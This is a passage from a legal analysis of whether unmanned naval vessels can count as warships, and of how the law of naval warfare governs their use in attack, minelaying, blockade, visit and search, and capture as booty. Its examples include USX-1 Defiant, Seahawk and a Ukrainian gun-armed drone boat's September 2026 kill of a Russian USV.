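
The vessels now at sea do not provide such a case. In August 2025, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, christened USX-1 *Defiant*, a ship designed never to have a human aboard (DARPA, 2025). The christening named the ship but did not bring it into service as a warship, which happens at commissioning. *Seahawk*, a 145-ton USV, is a more interesting candidate because it sailed with the *Theodore Roosevelt* carrier strike group in September 2026 on an operational deployment to the Middle East. But Naval Today's *US Navy deploys USV with Carrier Strike Group for first time* (2026) quotes Acting Navy Secretary Hung Cao calling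 it an "unmanned surface vessel" and does not mention a designation as a warship. Sailing with a carrier does not make *Seahawk* a warship, since supply ships also sail with carriers.

American planning documents also list unmanned vessels separately from warships. Defense One's *Drone boats make debut in Navy's 30-year shipbuilding plan* (2026) reports that the Navy wants a fleet of 299 warships, 68 auxiliaries and 83 unmanned vessels by 2031. If the Navy already regarded its large USVs as warships, one might expect it to include them in the 299. The separate listing is only mild evidence against warship status, because a shipbuilding plan sorts vessels for budgeting, not for the law of war. For the same reason, it would prove little if the Chief of Naval Operations recommended counting the medium USVs in the "battle force", the Navy's official fleet total, which also includes support ships.

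Allison (2026), in *Rules for Navy uncrewed surface vessels make progress*, quotes the British defence minister Luke Pollard telling Parliament in September that work continues on the "regulatory and classification framework" for USVs. Pollard describes the regulations for the Royal Navy's autonomous craft as a health, safety and environmental framework, so "classification" here seems to refer mainly to safety standards and probably has less to do with the legal question than the term suggests.

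*From technology to law* also covers Australia and Ukraine. Australia classifies remote and autonomous systems as "naval vessels", a category broader than warships. Ukraine, which has used sea drones in combat far more than most navies, calls them naval drones, strike drones or weapons, and there is no public evidence that it has registered them even as ships. It has sunk Russian warships without claiming that its drones are warships, so it has had little reason to make that claim.

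There is likewise no public evidence that any navy has commissioned a UMS as a warship. A navy may have done so secretly, since outsiders can seldom see naval registers. But a secret entry would do little to advance Heintschel von Heinegg's proposal, because other States can accept or reject a legal claim only if they know about it. Almost four years after he made the proposal, no State has publicly adopted it, although American doctrine would already allow the US Navy to do so.

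### The San Remo update

The San Remo experts may reach a conclusion before any navy makes a designation. Their project was delayed, partly by the pandemic and a shortage of money, according to the International Institute of Humanitarian Law's December 2024 statement, *Launching the drafting phase of the Project*. The statement announced a new drafting committee under Laurent Gisel of the International Committee of the Red Cross and a review of the expert group's membership to improve its gender and geographical balance. The institute hopes to finish in 2027 and intends to consult States during the work and at the end.

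The first meeting of this new phase took place in San Remo in September 2025, with 52 participants, according to the institute's *Newsletter N. 104* (2025). A larger conference at the institute the following week produced the *Sanremo Call to Action for IHL* (2025), which includes a call to clarify the legal status of unmanned maritime vehicles and their classification for the exercise of belligerent rights. The conference thus still treated the question as open more than two years after the Newport Manual appeared. According to the UK Government's *Status of the Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 1949* (2026), the experts at the first meeting examined a first set of existing rules for revision and were due to meet again in Singapore later in 2026.

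The experts could accept or reject Heintschel von Heinegg's reading by adding a sentence to the commentary about where the crew has to be. They would not have to rewrite the manual's definition of a warship to accept it.

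## What unmanned craft may do in war: attack, mines, blockade, and visit and search

The disagreement about crews matters more for some wartime tasks than for others. A navy can clear mines with an unmanned underwater vehicle without resolving it, but can hardly use an unmanned craft to order a neutral freighter to stop until it is resolved. Heintschel von Heinegg has written mostly about naval warfare in general, so most of the implications of his views for unmanned maritime systems in these roles must be inferred.

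### Attack

Heintschel von Heinegg wrote in the abstract of his 2018 chapter that a UMS becomes a means of warfare when a navy uses it to attack. He considers such a craft not unlawful in itself, even if it is autonomous, but its use must comply with targeting law. The main duties, set out in the San Remo Manual, require those who plan or carry out an attack to find out what they can about the target, take all feasible steps to hit only military objectives, and choose weapons that limit harm to civilians. They must call off the attack if that harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

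An officer who sends an explosive boat against a frigate in a naval port can do most of this in advance, since an enemy warship is nearly always a military objective. A merchant ship is a lawful target only in certain cases, for example if it carries enemy troops or clearly resists a search, and an autonomous USV might misclassify a ship with a broken radio as resisting. Nasu and Letts (2020), in *The Legal Characterization of Lethal Autonomous Maritime Systems*, give the example of armed autonomous craft watching a sea lane that both enemy warships and civilian ships use, which they consider unlawful if the craft cannot direct their attacks only at military objectives.

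In his 2024 Lieber Institute post, however, Heintschel von Heinegg says that denying UMS the status of warships would bar them from attacking at all. The two texts are compatible if a craft that carries weapons needs warship status and a craft that is itself a weapon does not. A torpedo needs no belligerent rights because the submarine that fires it has them, and the same is true of an explosive boat launched by a warship. Even an explosive boat launched from a beach seems no different from an anti-ship missile fired from a truck, and the truck does not need warship status.

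This fits the 2025 Newport Manual, which, according to Kraska's Lieber Institute post, classes the remotely controlled, expendable explosive boats of Russia and Ukraine as weapons. An old precedent is the fireship, which sailors filled with gunpowder, set alight and left to drift into an enemy fleet. Nasu and Letts likewise expect classification to depend on intended use, so a craft is likely to count as a torpedo if it is built for a single attack, but not if it is recoverable.

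If an explosive boat counts as a torpedo, it must sink or become harmless once it has finished its run. An ordinary torpedo that misses soon runs out of fuel, but the boat can turn round and try again, so it is hard to say when its run is over.

### The gun-armed drone boat of September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Ukraine's navy announced that one of its USVs had destroyed a Russian USV in the Black Sea. According to *The first USV duel* (2026), the Ukrainian boat was a Sargan-3000 with a 12.7 mm machine gun on a remotely operated mount. In *First-Ever Kill Of A Drone Boat By Another Drone Boat*, Altman and Ellis-Jones (2026) report the kill as a Ukrainian claim.

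The Newport description does not fit the Sargan. The boat attacked with a machine gun, so it did not have to destroy itself, and its operators could recover it and use it again. The gun was the weapon, and the boat carried it much as a crewed patrol boat would.

But the Sargan is not obviously a warship either, since there is no public sign that Ukraine has designated it as one. Under Heintschel von Heinegg's premise about belligerent rights, it therefore had no right to fire. This result is odd because Ukraine could lawfully have destroyed the same target by ramming it with an explosive boat.

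The second edition of the Newport Manual may offer a solution. It discusses small craft that no State has formally designated as warships, including boats that special forces use in attacks. If its reasoning covers a crewed raiding boat, it could also cover a Sargan under naval control, but this is an inference, and the Sargan has no sailors aboard. The gap has had little practical effect so far. The Russian USV was a lawful target, and Russia has reason not to raise an argument that could be used against its own unmanned boats. A neutral State would have much more reason to object if a Sargan fired on one of its merchant ships.

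### Mines

The main treaty on naval mines is Hague Convention VIII of 1907, which States adopted after the heavy use of mines in the Russo-Japanese War. It covers contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them, but lawyers widely agree that its principles extend to modern types. A moored mine must become harmless when it breaks loose, and a drifting mine must do so within an hour after the State that laid it loses control of it. Article 2 forbids laying mines off the enemy's coast for the sole purpose of intercepting commercial shipping. Heintschel von Heinegg sees little value in Article 2 because it is nearly impossible to prove that a State had no other purpose.

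The San Remo Manual also requires States to record where they lay mines and forbids them to mine neutral waters. They must provide safe alternative routes for neutral ships, and they must warn shipping unless the mines can detonate only against military objectives. In a 2014 article on minelaying, Heintschel von Heinegg argues that the law should preserve passage rights as far as possible in wartime, since more than 80 percent of imports and exports go by sea.

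All these duties apply when a UUV lays the mines. It is less clear whether the UUV has to be a warship. In his 2024 post, Heintschel von Heinegg equates belligerent rights with attacks and measures against merchant shipping. He also cites with approval the Newport Manual's distinction between mines that deny an area to the enemy, which are a method of warfare, and mines that attack a specific target, which are a means of warfare, a category the manual links closely to attack. Read literally, this would let an unmanned auxiliary close a channel with mines but not lay a single mine to attack a specific submarine. He does not draw that conclusion, and it is hard to accept, because a minefield that closes a channel can sink just as many ships as mines meant for specific targets.

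Mine clearance is the easiest case because blowing up a mine is neither an attack on a ship nor a measure against merchant shipping. The 2025 Newport Manual also accepts that small craft do this work without being warships. A navy can therefore keep its crewed ship outside the minefield and send in UUVs, whatever their status. Even a neutral State may clear mines that a belligerent has laid unlawfully, and the rule does not require it to use crewed ships.

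Some armed UUVs are arguably mines. The explanation to the San Remo Manual defines a mine as an explosive device laid in the water or on or under the seabed to damage ships or keep them out of an area. A UUV that travels to a harbour entrance, settles on the bottom and explodes when an enemy ship passes fits this definition. Travelling there by itself makes no difference, since the US Navy already has a "mobile mine" that does so. It also doesn't matter much if the UUV fires a torpedo instead of exploding. Nasu and Letts point out that the American CAPTOR mine fired a torpedo when it detected a hostile submarine.

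The answer changes if an operator decides on each shot. The UUV is then more like a submarine lying on the seabed, or a controlled mine, which someone on shore detonates. A War on the Rocks commentary compares one-way attack boats to "mobile naval mines" because they can wait in an area until told to detonate. The comparison is tactical, and a boat that waits for an order is easier to defend legally than one that explodes at whatever passes.

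If a waiting UUV is a mine, it has to become harmless when its navy loses control of it. Radio works badly under water, so a UUV may be out of contact for days, and it would be useless if every break in contact counted as loss of control. The law treats a moored contact mine, which has no radio link, as under control while its mooring holds. By analogy, a UUV could count as under control while it stays in its assigned area and follows its settings, and would have to disarm itself if it drifted out.

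The Newport distinction is also harder to apply to a UUV than to an ordinary mine. A UUV that fires only at the recorded sound of one class of enemy submarine is a means of warfare, and the San Remo Manual requires no warning about it. With new instructions, but no visible change, the same craft could close the channel to everyone. The State would then owe neutral shipping a warning.

### Blockade

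A blockade bars ships of every flag from entering or leaving an enemy coast or port, whatever they carry. The blockading State must declare when the blockade begins, which coast it covers and how long neutral ships have to leave. It must also notify those affected, apply the blockade to all flags alike, and leave neutral ports open. The blockade must be effective. In *Naval Blockade* (2000), Heintschel von Heinegg traces these rules to the 1856 Paris Declaration and the 1909 London Declaration. The London Declaration never entered into force, but he finds its principles widely accepted as customary law.

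Unmanned maritime systems do not affect the declaration or notification of a blockade, which a government can do from an office. They might make impartiality more important. In 2000 Heintschel von Heinegg thought that favouring some flags was impractical because ships were hard to identify, but software that recognises individual ships would make it quite easy to let some through.

Effectiveness is the difficult requirement for a blockade. The Paris Declaration calls for a force "sufficient really to prevent access" to the coast, a rule adopted in reaction to "paper blockades", which governments announced without sending enough ships. There is no minimum number of ships, and they need not be close to shore. When the Chinese Nationalists closed Communist-held ports in 1949, their reconnaissance aircraft constantly monitored traffic, which helped the Nationalists enforce the closure. Long-range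 USVs could do the same today, even as auxiliaries. The blockading force must still capture or attack ships that try to get through, which on Heintschel von Heinegg's premise requires warships or military aircraft. Nasu and Letts would also accept craft that a warship launches and sufficiently controls.

Whether UMS could maintain a blockade alone depends on how one reads his view of mines. He accepts mines as part of a blockade, but generally not as the only means of maintaining it, because some vessels have a right to pass and mines cannot let them through. He therefore says that "manned units", usually including at least one surface ship, must be near the blockaded area. He regards the American mining of Haiphong in 1972 as a single incident, so it does not change his view. He makes an exception for controlled mines, which may be enough by themselves.

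That exception suggests that a person must be able to tell a relief ship from a blockade runner and hold fire. An operator ashore can do this through a USV's cameras and radio. If so, remotely controlled USVs with warship status could replace the manned units, but a field of autonomous craft that attack anything crossing a line could not. This is an inference. Heintschel von Heinegg's chapter says "manned", and he wrote it before this was a practical question. But he interprets the same word in Article 29 in light of its purpose, and his own chapter can reasonably be read the same way.

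Because a blockade's effectiveness is a question of fact, an enemy might end a blockade enforced only by USVs without sinking any of them, if it jammed their control links for long enough.

In 2000 Heintschel von Heinegg accepted that a blockade is illegal if the expected damage to the civilian population is excessive compared with the military advantage, but in 2024 he endorsed the Newport Manual's view that this test is not customary law, because a blockade is not an attack. The change does not give UMS any new powers. A USV can watch a blockade line without attacking anyone, but if it fires on a ship that tries to cross, that is still an attack and targeting law applies.

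### Visit and search

The San Remo Manual allows visit and search only outside neutral waters and only on reasonable grounds for suspecting that the merchant ship is liable to capture. Its rules assume that the searching side has people to send aboard. The second edition of the Newport Manual cites as a recent example the Russian corvette *Vasily Bykov*'s search of the Palau-flagged freighter *Şükrü Okan* in Bulgaria's EEZ.

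Suppose the USV in the opening case finds the neutral-flagged merchant ship on the high seas, and its operators have good reason to suspect the ship is carrying contraband (war-related goods bound for the enemy). If the USV is a warship, the operators can order the merchant ship by radio to stop. If the captain clearly refuses after a warning, the merchant ship becomes liable to attack, subject to targeting law. If the captain obeys, the USV has no crew to board the ship and open its containers.

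Nasu and Letts suggest that this practical difficulty might prevent autonomous craft from being warships or operating as such. That seems too strong, because the San Remo Manual also gives the right of visit and search to military aircraft, and a patrol plane cannot board a freighter either. A craft's inability to board limits how it can use the right, but does not show that it lacks the right.

The operators could wait for a helicopter with a boarding team, or ask the captain to change destination, which the manual allows as an alternative to a search if the neutral ship consents. Without consent, they could order the freighter to a suitable port for inspection, but only if a search at sea is "impossible or unsafe". A storm would clearly qualify, but it is much less clear that a search is impossible when the only obstacle is the navy's choice to send an unmanned boat. If that were enough,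 a belligerent could use cheap USVs to divert every suspicious freighter for several days at the neutral shipowner's expense. A fairer reading would allow diversion only if no boarding team could arrive within a reasonable time. The manual does not say this, and its drafters had no reason to consider it in 1994.

If the USV is a component of a nearby frigate, its order to stop counts as the frigate's. The freighter has the same duty to obey and faces the same risk if it resists. The frigate can send sailors across in a boat, so its commander would have trouble claiming that a search was impossible because the USV arrived first. This is probably the most useful arrangement for a navy at present, since it does not depend on the argument about Article 29, but it works only while the frigate is close by.

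An auxiliary USV can follow a neutral freighter, film it, question the captain and report its position to a warship. The captain can ignore the questions and sail on, and doing so is not resistance to a lawful search. If the USV opened fire, it would be making an unlawful attack on a neutral ship. The captain could agree to a diversion, but consent given under threat from an armed USV would carry little weight.

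All three craft may look the same from the freighter's bridge. The captain sees a grey boat with a number on it, hears a voice on the radio, and has to guess whether the ship can lawfully disobey or might be sunk for it. Heintschel von Heinegg's 2023 proposal to enter unmanned maritime systems in public registers of warships would help, whatever its effect on customary law, because the captain's company could look up the number.

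### Unmanned craft as targets and booty

The legal status of a UMS matters least when it is the target, because an enemy's warships, auxiliaries and weapons are all military objectives. The Oslo Manual also classes an enemy's military UMS as military objectives. It protects neutral UMS unless they contribute effectively to the enemy's military action, for example as part of its intelligence system. Enemy UMS used only for non-military scientific work are exempt from capture under the manual.

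When a belligerent captures an enemy warship, the ship becomes booty of war and belongs to the captor at once. The Lieber Institute's *War Booty in the Modern Law of Armed Conflict* explains that a prize court does not have to approve this, although it would for a private merchant ship, and that the captor may destroy the warship or add it to its own fleet. In 1956 Israel captured the Egyptian warship *Ibrahim el Awal*, repaired it and put it into service as *Haifa*. Heintschel von Heinegg (2018) explains in *Belligerent Obligations under Article 18(1) of the Second Geneva Convention* that sovereign immunity does not protect a warship from the enemy during the war.

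That article is about searching wrecks for the dead, and he excludes UMS because their wrecks are unlikely to contain bodies. The Oslo Manual expressly applies the law of booty to military UMS, and it would be strange to exempt captured drones from a rule that lets an enemy keep a captured frigate.

UMS raise one new problem, because someone who breaks into a USV's control link can steer it without touching it. Heintschel von Heinegg writes that capture requires the enemy to take physical possession of the vessel and to intend to capture it. By that definition, the USV would probably not become booty until the hijackers had brought it into port or tied a line to it. Under the Oslo Manual, however, whoever seizes control this way becomes responsible for how the craft is used from then on.

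Sinking a vessel is not capture either, but he argues that until hostilities end, a belligerent may salvage an enemy wreck and keep it. If the same rule applies to UMS, Ukraine could raise and keep the Russian boat that the Sargan sank, provided it did so during the war. A neutral salvage company would need Russia's permission.
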